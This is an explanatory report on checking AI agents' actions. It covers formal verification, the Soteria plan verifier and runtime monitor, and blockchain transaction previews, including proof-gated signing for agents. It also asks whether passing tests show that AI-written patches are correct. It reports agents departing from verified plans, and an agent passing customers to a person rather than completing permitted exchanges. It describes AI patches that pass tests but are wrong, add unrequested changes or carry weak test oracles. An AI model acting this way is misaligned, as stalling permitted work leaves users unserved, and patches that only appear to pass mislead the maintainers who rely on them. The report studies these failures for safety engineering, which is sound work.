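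The security companies Zellic and V12 started work on x86 in mid-September 2026. By the end of October, they had a proof that covers runs of a Linux program linked with glibc, from launch to exit.

For a guard, results like these make some tools more trustworthy. If an agent uses a verified library to open a file from a stranger, the file can't crash the library or corrupt its memory as long as the proof's conditions hold. The proof doesn't cover whether the agent should have opened the file or forwarded its contents afterwards.

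### What a proof takes for granted

The proof about the payment tool assumed that numbers can grow without limit, but a 32-bit number has a maximum. If the tool stores balances in cents as signed 32-bit integers, a deposit that takes an account past about $21.5 million would turn its balance into a large negative number. The proof also assumed that nothing else changes a balance during a transfer. If two transfers of $80 each read a balance of $100 before either writes, both go through, even though the account can cover only one. A verifier can model fixed-size numbers and simultaneous transfers, but only if someone thinks to include them.

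The specification can also be too weak. Without the requirement that the recipient gets exactly $n$ more, a function that does nothing would satisfy the postcondition, because no account would be overdrawn and the total would stay the same. The x86 proof deliberately settles for a weaker guarantee than someone who had read only "verified from launch to exit" might expect. It establishes that every run that reaches the program's main part ends as specified, but it does not rule out getting stuck or crashing during glibc's startup. Leip states this openly, along with assumptions about the particular processor, the memory that Linux will grant and the absence of outside interference.

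In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems that researchers had verified, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together and have to agree on data even if messages get lost. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

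| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to files, the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, where unverified distributed systems have often had them. The proofs worked within their limits, and the bugs were concentrated in the parts that the proofs assumed to be correct. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample, so the proportions may be different in commercial software. The study's practical lesson was to test those assumed parts, and the researchers built a toolkit for this that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

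Similar gaps still turn up. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof rested on the assumption that this code was correct. On an Ethereum Foundation site, Gunton reviews the verification of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. The proofs established strong properties for some components, but Gunton describes limits that were known from the start and further gaps that were found only later.

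One useful figure for any verified system is therefore how much material people still have to get right. In *AlphaProof Code*, Google DeepMind's Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the Signal messenger. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. This greatly reduces what people need to review, to about 0.4% of the total, but a mistake in those lines could make the guarantee worthless even if the proof is valid.

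Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part of verification has shifted from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the evidence supports their conclusion, and the airline's rule writers had the same difficulty.

### Proving an agent's plan

An agent's next step depends on a language model, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will do. A plan is easier to verify because it is a short program. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, proves that the plan follows the rules, and still checks each call because the agent may depart from the plan.

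Preparation happens once for each company policy. A language model drafted a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for every tool and translated the policy into logical formulas. The researchers then checked the policy clause by clause, correcting and completing the formulas. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks. The airline benchmark has 24 formulas, the shop benchmark has 33, and the set of file and office tasks has 41.

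When a customer asks to cancel a reservation, the agent writes a plan in a small language made for writing such plans. The plan is a set of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide which path to take. In the paper's example, the plan looks up the reservation, computes how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours or less. Otherwise it refuses.

Soteria translates this plan into logical statements for Dafny, an existing program verifier, and checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan never reaches a state with no way forward, and that every path through the plan complies with the policy. The example fails the last check because the airline forbids cancelling a reservation after the customer has flown part of it, and no path checks the flight status. The planner gets this diagnosis and revises the plan before any tool runs.

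Soteria makes several of the compromises that undecidability forces on verifiers. The plan language doesn't allow a plan to return to an earlier state, Dafny times out on a state after 10 seconds, and people had to help with the specifications. The planner can also reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as a refund. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If a plan never passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and warns the agent about the remaining rules.

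When the agent starts to act, it has the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but it may choose other calls, for example to answer a side question about another booking. Before each call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the extended trace would violate any formula. If so, it blocks the call and gives the reason, and the agent can go back to the plan to find a permitted next step. After the call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. A mismatch means that the contract described the tool incorrectly, so Soteria stops the task, although the tool has already acted by then.

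The plan also helps with requirements that a monitor can't enforce by blocking actions, such as the rule in the file tasks that the agent must read a file back after writing it. The verifier can reject any plan in which a successful path omits this read, and Soteria checks at the end whether any requirement is still outstanding.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. In the table, "best other" is the best result achieved with no guard, AgentSpec, or either of two other guards.

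| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best other | Shop: Soteria | Files and office: best other | Files and office: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

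Soteria had no rule violations with any model, while the other methods always had some. The same formulas block calls and count violations, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. As in Yu and colleagues' test, the score would not count violations of a requirement that the researchers had overlooked.

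The definition of success matters most for the file and office tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them without a guard and 18.6% with Soteria, but most of the tasks it completed without a guard involved a violation. Some of the rules concern real damage, such as deleting data files, while others require good habits, such as reading a file back, and a user might prefer a finished task even if the agent skipped that step.

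The proofs' contribution is also doubtful. On the airline tasks, the researchers added the parts of Soteria one at a time for two models. Verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, because a proof about a plan doesn't cover what an agent does when it departs from that plan. Adding the monitor last reduced violations to zero and raised success from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers didn't test the monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, which used the same specifications translated into its own format. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria's success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

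The plan seems to have helped mainly by giving the agent its next step. In the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without Soteria often gathered all the information for an exchange and then passed the customer to a person. It made the required change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it used Soteria. That explains much of the rise from 46.5% to 90.4%, and it has little to do with preventing harm. It does make the guard more attractive to a company that accepts the cost. Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, so an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. On the file tasks, where one plan is enough, the cost fell by more than half.

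### Can a proof cover the world outside?

Soteria's proofs are about an airline's database, where a cancellation is a change to a record. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made a far more ambitious proposal, in which an AI system would come with a world model (a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. The guarantee could also be probabilistic, such as an upper bound on the chance of a harmful outcome.

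One argument for this approach is that a system may behave well in every test and badly in a situation that nobody tried. If the system is sufficiently capable, one such failure could be catastrophic. Engineers already calculate the risk of failure for aircraft and nuclear plants instead of waiting to observe it. The approach also doesn't need a perfect model of the world. A cautious model can include every outcome that might happen, and a proof that covers all of them also covers the real one.

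Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease or the manipulation of a population, nobody has a detailed enough model of the human body or of society, or can measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. Dickson expected guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods, and doubted that more capable AI would soon change this.

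A car shows how far a cautious model can go. At a speed $v$, with brakes that slow it by at least $d$ each second, a car stops within

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and $d = 6$, that is 33 metres, and a verifier can prove that a car which keeps a longer distance won't hit a stationary obstacle. On ice, $d$ may be 1.5, and the car needs 133 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about $d$ is false. A cautious designer could assume ice all year round, which would make the car safe, but hardly anyone would want to use it. In a guard, the same caution would cause false blocks. The designer can assume the worst case only because the physics of braking is well understood, and there is no comparable formula for how a lonely customer will react to an email.

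The projects of autumn 2026 settle one part of this dispute by showing that companies can produce proofs for real software at a tolerable cost. That was reasonable to doubt in 2024, but companies now produce millions of lines of them. However, these projects all dealt with environments that people had designed and documented, such as a processor's instruction set or a communication protocol. Even there, the remaining errors tend to come from the model and the specification, and cheaper proofs don't remove them. The critics' main objection was about the model and the specification, so it still stands for actions whose harm depends on people's reactions or on biology.

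Many useful guarantees probably fall between the two extremes. A proof can establish that an agent never sends more than 50 emails a day, or that a laboratory robot never heats a sample above 80 degrees if its thermometer works. Such limits concern the agent's outputs and the equipment next to it, and they may prevent much harm without any model of what happens further away. But a proof can't establish that 50 emails and 80 degrees are safe, so someone still has to decide that.

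## How reliable are previews of blockchain transactions?

A guard usually can't rehearse a payment because it can't copy the bank's computers, but it can rehearse a blockchain transaction. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, and many independent computers each keep a copy. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the record also includes smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and pay it out according to their code. A contract might exchange one currency for another or collect donations. Anybody can copy the relevant part of the record, including the contracts, and try out a transaction before sending it.

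### From a click to a committed transaction

A wallet is an app or browser extension that keeps the secret key to a user's account. It uses the key to sign transactions, attaching a code to each one that proves the account holder approved exactly that transaction. Normally, the user clicks a button such as "Swap" or "Donate" on a website, the website composes a transaction, and the wallet asks the user to approve it. The wallet then sends the signed transaction to the network, where it waits until a computer adds it to a block, a batch of transactions that run in a fixed order. If the contract hits an error, the network rolls back everything the transaction did and keeps only the fee. Otherwise the transaction takes effect, and no bank can reverse it.

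Users can easily approve a transaction that does something they didn't intend. The *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025), from the wallet company Zengo, explains that a transaction contains a contract's address and an encoded function name with its arguments. Almost nobody can work out from these what the function will do. A website can promise a gift but compose a transaction that empties the user's account. An AI agent that controls a wallet faces the same risk, since an email or a webpage can mislead it too.

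Many wallets show a preview of a transaction. The wallet, or a service it uses, copies the blockchain's current state, including the user's balance and the contract's code, and runs the transaction on the copy. It collects the notices that contracts issue when money moves or a permission changes. The wallet then shows the user a summary, such as "You send $20,000 and receive 9.90 ETH" (ETH is Ethereum's own currency).

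An exchange contract can't take a user's tokens without permission, so the user first authorises it to spend them, either up to a limit or, often, without one. Granting permission doesn't change the user's balance, so a preview that shows only balances would show no change, even though the contract could later take all the tokens the permission covers.

### A correct preview of the wrong state

Blockchain transactions are unusually well suited to simulation because the state is public and contract code is deterministic, so the same transaction in the same state always has the same result. In the earlier notation, the estimate $T'(s,a)$ should equal the real result $T(s,a)$. But a wallet can't keep the state that its trial produced, as CAPER, the guard for shell commands, can. The network has to run the transaction again, in whatever state the blockchain has reached by then.

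Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000 ETH and $2 million in digital dollars. It sets its price by keeping the product of the two holdings constant, here without a fee:

$$x\,y = 1{,}000 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 2\times10^9$$

A user wants to buy ETH for $20,000. The contract would then hold $2.02 million, so it would keep $2\times10^9 / 2{,}020{,}000 \approx 990.10$ ETH and pay out the other 9.90. The preview shows 9.90 ETH, and the user signs. But before the transaction runs, someone else buys ETH for $500,000.

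| | Contract's dollars | Contract's ETH | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 2,000,000 → 2,020,000 | 1,000 → 990.10 | 9.90 ETH |
| Real transaction | 2,500,000 → 2,520,000 | 800 → 793.65 | 6.35 ETH |

The user gets 36% less than the preview showed, although the preview was correct for the state it used. The other purchase may be a coincidence, but waiting transactions are often public, so someone may have deliberately traded ahead of this one.

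*Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 browser extensions with a total of about 110 million monthly users. Ten offered previews, and all ten could show a result that differed from the real one. This count doesn't measure how often users encounter the problem, but SC Media reported one case in which 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,000, was stolen in January 2025 after a preview had become outdated.

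A preview can also leave out things that happened in the trial. Zengo points out that most previews rely on standard notices about transfers and permissions. They may not show other changes, such as a contract getting a new owner. Some older tokens issue notices in their own formats, and some contracts are designed to behave differently in a preview.

To save fees, some websites ask the user to sign a message that somebody can submit later, such as an offer to sell a digital collectible. No transaction runs when the user signs, so an ordinary preview can't show the outcome.

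### Two forms of the same permission

Many extensions also warn the user if a transaction matches a rule about risky requests. In the tests by Hu, He and Wang, 20 of the 39 extensions flagged one form of unlimited permission but not another with the same effect. Rule matching failed here much as a rule that looks for `rm` misses `make clean`. A guard that ran the transaction and read the resulting permissions could detect that both forms grant the same permission.

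Even a guard that recognised every unlimited permission would also need to check who was receiving it. The researchers counted 1,146,213 Ethereum transactions that granted one between April 2024 and April 2025, or more than 3,000 a day. Many of these presumably went to ordinary exchanges, because an unlimited permission saves the user from paying for a new one before each trade. Stopping them all would therefore produce many false blocks. Zengo recommends showing the recipient's reputation next to the preview.

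### Checking the data behind a preview

A phone can't easily store the whole blockchain, so most wallets get their data, or the finished preview, from an outside service. If an attacker controls the service, the preview can show a donation to charity while the real transaction sends the money elsewhere. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes how a wallet could verify the data and run the preview itself.

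Each block includes a state root, a short fingerprint computed from all the accounts and their contents. The wallet requests the current root from several independent services and stops if the answers differ. It then fetches every balance and piece of contract code that the transaction will read, along with a chain of fingerprints connecting each item to the root. If somebody has altered an item, the fingerprints won't match. The wallet runs the transaction on the user's own device only after these checks pass.

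The method protects against false data, but the state can still change before the real transaction runs. A dishonest service could also supply correct proofs for most items and leave one out. The developers plan to check after the trial that the transaction read only verified items, but their proposal doesn't yet include this check. Because all the services must agree, a single offline service can also prevent the preview.

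### Cancelling a transaction that turns out differently

In the example of the $20,000 purchase, the user could have required at least 9.80 ETH, about 1% less than the preview showed. The network would then have rolled back the purchase, and the user would have lost only the fee. If $s_1$ is the state in which the transaction really runs and $\Phi$ is the set of conditions, the rule is

$$\text{commit } a \iff T(s_1,a) \models \Phi$$

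The network checks the conditions as part of the transaction, so nothing can change the state between the check and the commit. This combines the two methods by checking the effects of the real run against a specification.

The Stacks blockchain has such conditions built in, called post-conditions. In an example from Stacks, a user wants to donate 5 STX, the blockchain's currency, but the contract ignores that amount and tries to take 100. The signed transaction includes the condition that exactly 5 STX may leave the account, so the network cancels the transaction. By default, the network also cancels any transfer that the conditions don't mention.

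Post-conditions cover who sends an asset and how much, but not who has it at the end. A buyer could require the exchange to send at least 9.80 ETH, but couldn't require that the ETH go to the buyer. The website's developer usually writes the conditions. The wallet displays them before the user signs, but the user has to notice if they are too loose.

On Ethereum, a wallet that is itself a smart contract can enforce conditions. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* describes an option called "Added protection", which cancels the transaction if the real result doesn't match the preview. The fee is somewhat higher because the network has to do the extra check. The user still has to decide whether the previewed result is good.

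Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, adds a spending policy for AI agents, so that a person doesn't have to judge each preview. The guard runs the proposed transaction on a copy and calculates the unexplained loss $L$, which is the value that leaves the wallet without an equal return or a payment to an approved recipient. If $V$ is the total value sent out, apart from such payments, the policy requires

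$$L \le 0.03\,V + \$25$$

For the $20,000 purchase, the limit is $625. At $2,000 per ETH, the minimum of 9.80 ETH is worth $19,600, so the loss is at most $400. Every result that meets the condition therefore also satisfies the policy, whatever happened on the blockchain in the meantime. The guard uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to confirm this for all prices within 0.5% of the quoted ones. It then signs the transaction with the conditions attached. Other conditions limit the permissions that remain afterwards, protect the ownership of the wallet's contracts and check what approved recipients receive.

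Ghosh tested several guards on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios.

| Guard | Missed harm (of 140) | False blocks (of 120) | Attackers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 0 | $12.18 million |
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 40 | 20 | $558,000 |
| Preview checked against the policy | 59 | 3 | $855,000 |
| Preview and conditions, except on what recipients get | 19 | 3 | $80,000 |
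| Preview and all conditions | 9 | 3 | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the state changed after the check. The preview without conditions missed all 50, and the list missed 40. With all the conditions attached, attackers gained nothing in any of the 50. The network rolled back 40 transactions, and the other ten went through without a loss.

The check on the amount recipients receive prevented harm in ten scenarios. In each, the wallet sent exactly the amount in the preview, but the recipient received only 10% to 70% of it. A condition that covers only what leaves the wallet can't detect this shortfall.

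The nine remaining cases of missed harm were series of trades in which each trade lost a little money but complied with the policy. Checking each trade individually could not have stopped them without a stricter policy. A limit of $5,000 per session kept the loss in each scenario below $4,800.

That limit also affects honest users, because ordinary fees and price changes count towards it. In five longer sessions, the guard let through 183 of 200 harmless transactions. Four of the other 17 would have failed anyway. When prices in the simulated exchanges drifted from the reference prices, only 155 got through.

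These numbers come from Ghosh's own scenarios, which use simplified contracts, so they don't measure how much harm the guard would prevent on a real blockchain. An independent audit also found that the first version could count money as paid that the recipient had not received. The result for the 50 scenarios is easier to generalise, because a preview has no information about later changes, while the conditions apply when the transaction runs. But how much this matters depends on how often the state changes enough after a preview to cause harm, which Ghosh hasn't measured on real transactions.

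### When a preview reassures the reviewer

Ghosh also had a language model review 60 of the harmful and 60 of the harmless scenarios. In one test, the model read the user's task and the decoded transactions. In a second test, it also read the preview. It prevented 58.3% of the harm in each test.

The total didn't change, but the results for some scenarios did. With the preview, the model approved 98% of the harmless scenarios instead of 85%, and it recognised a fake exchange in all five variants instead of one. In five other variants, an attacker changed the contract after the preview had shown a normal trade. The model approved all five with the preview and only two without it. This is a small sample, but CAPER's weaker approver also let more harm through when it had the observed effects, even though those effects included the damage, which hadn't yet happened when the preview was made here.

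The model did have one advantage over the preview. Without seeing any simulated effects, and before anyone had moved the price, it refused all five variants of a large trade that set no minimum price. It also refused five harmless trades because they too set no minimum price.

### Describing what the signer approves

Another remedy is to translate the request into ordinary words instead of predicting its result. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a standard file that describes a contract's functions. The file lists the contract addresses it applies to and gives each function a label or a sentence with blanks, such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills in the blanks from the transaction the user is about to sign.

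In an example from Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a wallet without the file may show the user the numbers 500000000000000000 and 800000000. With the file, it can show that the user is exchanging 0.5 ETH for at least 800 USDC, a digital dollar, and when the offer expires. A hardware wallet, a separate device that keeps the key and signs transactions, can show this on its own screen, where malware on the user's computer can't easily change it.

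In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security companies and the Ethereum Foundation launched the format as an open standard, and the foundation became the neutral steward of the public registry that holds the files. According to *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers can confirm its accuracy, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. The standard is still a draft.

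A description covers the requested action, which may be very different from what happens. If a website sets the minimum price to zero, an accurate description would show that the user should expect "at least 0 ETH", and the user would have to recognise the danger. Castillo and colleagues also warn that a false description can make a harmful transaction look safe, and that token and recipient names come from outside sources that may be wrong. Developers can replace the code of some contracts without changing the address, and the description then needs updating too. If a transaction contains a call to another contract that has no description, the wallet may show only a string of characters. Trail of Bits notes that users can still lose money through a flaw in a contract even when its description is clear.

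### What would have stopped the Bybit theft?

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to approve a transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had tampered with the website that the signers used to manage the wallet. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) reported that outside investigators had found no compromise of the exchange's own systems.

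People often cite the theft to argue for better previews and descriptions, and Bruikman cites it as a case of blind signing. But Rivas and colleagues didn't test what a preview would have shown, so we can't tell from their analysis whether one would have alerted the signers.

There is somewhat more evidence for a rule. Rivas and colleagues think that an internal service that checked transactions against set policies "may have prevented this attack". Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that the wallet's settings allowed the type of operation the attackers used, which an ordinary transfer doesn't need. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a guard that would send such operations through a separate approval process. The check would have to read the data the signers were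 about to sign, because the website was showing them something else. Trail of Bits recommends doing this on a separate, secure computer.

A complete ban on that type of operation would have blocked a similar, legitimate transaction that Bybit made in January. With a separate approval process, the company could still have made that transaction, but somebody would have had to tell the legitimate request from the malicious one.

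## What do passing tests tell a code reviewer?

A coding agent that works on a shared program usually submits its change as a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer (someone responsible for the program) can merge or send back. Merging is the point of commitment, because other people build on the change from then on. The maintainer normally has a set of tests to help with the decision.

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with a test oracle, which is whatever decides if the result is correct. The oracle may be an expected value that a programmer typed in, the output of an older version, a general rule, or a person looking at the screen. A test therefore joins a trial run to a partial specification. If $f$ is the code, $X$ the set of tested inputs and $O$ the oracle, a full set of passes establishes that

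$$O(x, f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

and nothing about any other input, whereas a proof would cover them all.

Suppose a shop refunds an order that several people paid for together. This function divides the refund, in cents, into equal shares:

```
split(total, n):
    share = total // n
    return [share] * n
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, and the last line returns $n$ copies of the share. Two passing tests check that 900 cents split among three people gives 300 each and that 1,000 cents split among four gives 250 each. But 1,000 cents split among three people gives 333 each, so the shop keeps a cent that it owes.

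Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Either test runs every line of `split`, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch, is also complete because `split` has none. Low coverage is a useful warning that part of the code is untested. Full coverage is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because a line can work for some values and fail for others.

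The oracle can also be too weak. A test that tried splitting 1,000 cents among three people and checked only that the function didn't crash would pass. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classified 86,156 changes that coding agents had made to test files and found weak or no explicit signs of an oracle in 80.2% of them. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a small edit to an existing test may not touch the comparison, which can be elsewhere in the file. Among newly created test files, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

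Another way to judge tests is to put small faults into the code, one at a time, and count how many make a test fail. By this measure, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found that tests written by Claude were no weaker than human ones. But the measure can't reveal a fault that is already in the code. Both tests of `split` would fail if someone changed its division to a multiplication, yet they pass despite the lost cent.

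### Does reading find more than running?

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults using three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they used the specification to identify groups of inputs that should behave alike, then chose some inputs from each group and some from its edges. In structural testing, they looked at the code and chose inputs until every statement had run. Lott and Rombach group code reading with formal proof because neither runs the program.

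The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a numeric data type and a small database, with 34 faults among them. Every participant used all three techniques, each on a different program.

The professionals found the most faults by reading, followed by functional and then structural testing. They also found the most faults per hour by reading. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other group the techniques didn't differ.

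Reading was best for finding interface faults, where parts of a program pass each other the wrong data, while functional testing was best for finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. Readers gave the most accurate estimates of what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers gave the least accurate. A programmer whose tests have all passed may therefore have a poor idea of how many faults remain.

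Later experiments didn't confirm that reading is better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Three Defect-Detection Techniques* (Kamsties and Lott, 1995) found no clear difference in effectiveness between the techniques when students used them, though functional testing was the most efficient. *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (Wood, Roper and colleagues, 1997) found that the techniques performed similarly overall, with results that varied by program and fault, and that combining them worked better than using any one alone. In an experiment by Juristo and Vegas (2003), reading did worse than both kinds of testing.

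The most reliable finding is therefore that reading and testing complement each other. All these programs were also short enough to read from beginning to end, whereas a maintainer can't read all of a million-line project.

### Passing patches that behave differently

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 reported issues from real Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes). The benchmark then runs tests that came with the original human fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems.

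Researchers first ran all the tests in each project, because the benchmark had used only the test files that the human fix changed. This alone showed that 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark were wrong.

They then used a language model to write new tests that would pass with one patch and fail with the other. Their software, PatchDiff, selected functions that run the changed code and that the project's own tests call directly, since developers usually have definite expectations of these functions. The model received both patches and examples of how the tests reach the changed code. PatchDiff ran each promising test 20 times with each patch to discard tests that gave inconsistent results. It found that 29.6% of the passing AI patches behaved differently from the human patches.

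One of them concerned a function that creates a point from two coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, the function rejected ordinary numbers with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI patch skipped that check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let the function accept imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

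A patch that behaves differently from the human patch isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. For example, one issue was about a failure to save certain figures, and it didn't specify whether a reloaded figure should keep its link to the drawing area. The figure kept the link with the human patch and lost it with the AI patch.

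Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the cases they were sure of that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The true share is higher if some of the 51 undecided patches were wrong. Half of the 22 wrong patches had also passed every existing test in the project.

Tests can also reject good code. A test written for one fix may require details that another correct fix doesn't share. OpenAI makes this point in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), where its reasons for dropping the benchmark include flawed tests and models having seen the answers in training. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 patches that had passed the benchmark but failed a stricter set of tests. They reclassified eight as correct, so a guard using the stricter tests would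 have wrongly blocked those eight. Seven had failed over a detail the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken.

### What do maintainers object to?

In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) compared the benchmark's results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards, so METR expressed the AI results as a percentage of this 68% rate.

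Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The average acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR favored the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, but the agents were also at a disadvantage because they could not respond to comments and try again, as a human contributor normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

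The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, errors that better tests could have caught. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The share of patches they accepted hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Test results alone would have suggested much more progress than the maintainers saw.

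In an earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge.

| Problem | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
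| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with working code, but seemingly not with good documentation or design. Four pull requests are far too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern makes sense because a test of what a function returns doesn't check its documentation. METR estimated that the four would have needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the roughly 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks. Poor documentation and design matter most in large, long-lived projects such as these two. A maintainer might reasonably ignore them in a script that someone will run once.

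Tests are particularly weak at detecting work that nobody requested. One AI patch in the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu fixed the reported bug but also repeated an unrelated line, which put duplicate entries in a list. Of the 22 patches they judged wrong, eight were wrong because of a faulty addition that had no counterpart in the human fix. An unnecessary addition that works correctly is even harder to catch because every test will pass, and it leaves the maintainers with more code to look after. A reviewer who reads the diff with the request in mind will see the addition immediately.

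Reviewers still commonly complained about the scope and purpose of AI code in late 2026. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes reviewing for the database project Apache DataFusion, where open pull requests reached 500 in mid-October. Lamb still sees much AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected AI fixes and found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Among the rest, the most common reason was relevance, ahead of poor implementation.

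*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists unreasonable size and insufficient evidence of verification among maintainers' reasons for dismissing AI contributions. Similarly, the 239 practitioners whom Roy (2026) surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fits the project, and validation beyond the automatic checks before spending effort on a review.

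Some newer benchmarks try to measure these qualities. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which maintainers define what they would merge and each patch is scored for correctness, test quality, scope and style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark combines hidden tests with the maintainers' written criteria. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

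Maintainers' approval is an imperfect check too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged AI patches that were meant to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

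### Checking a rule on many inputs

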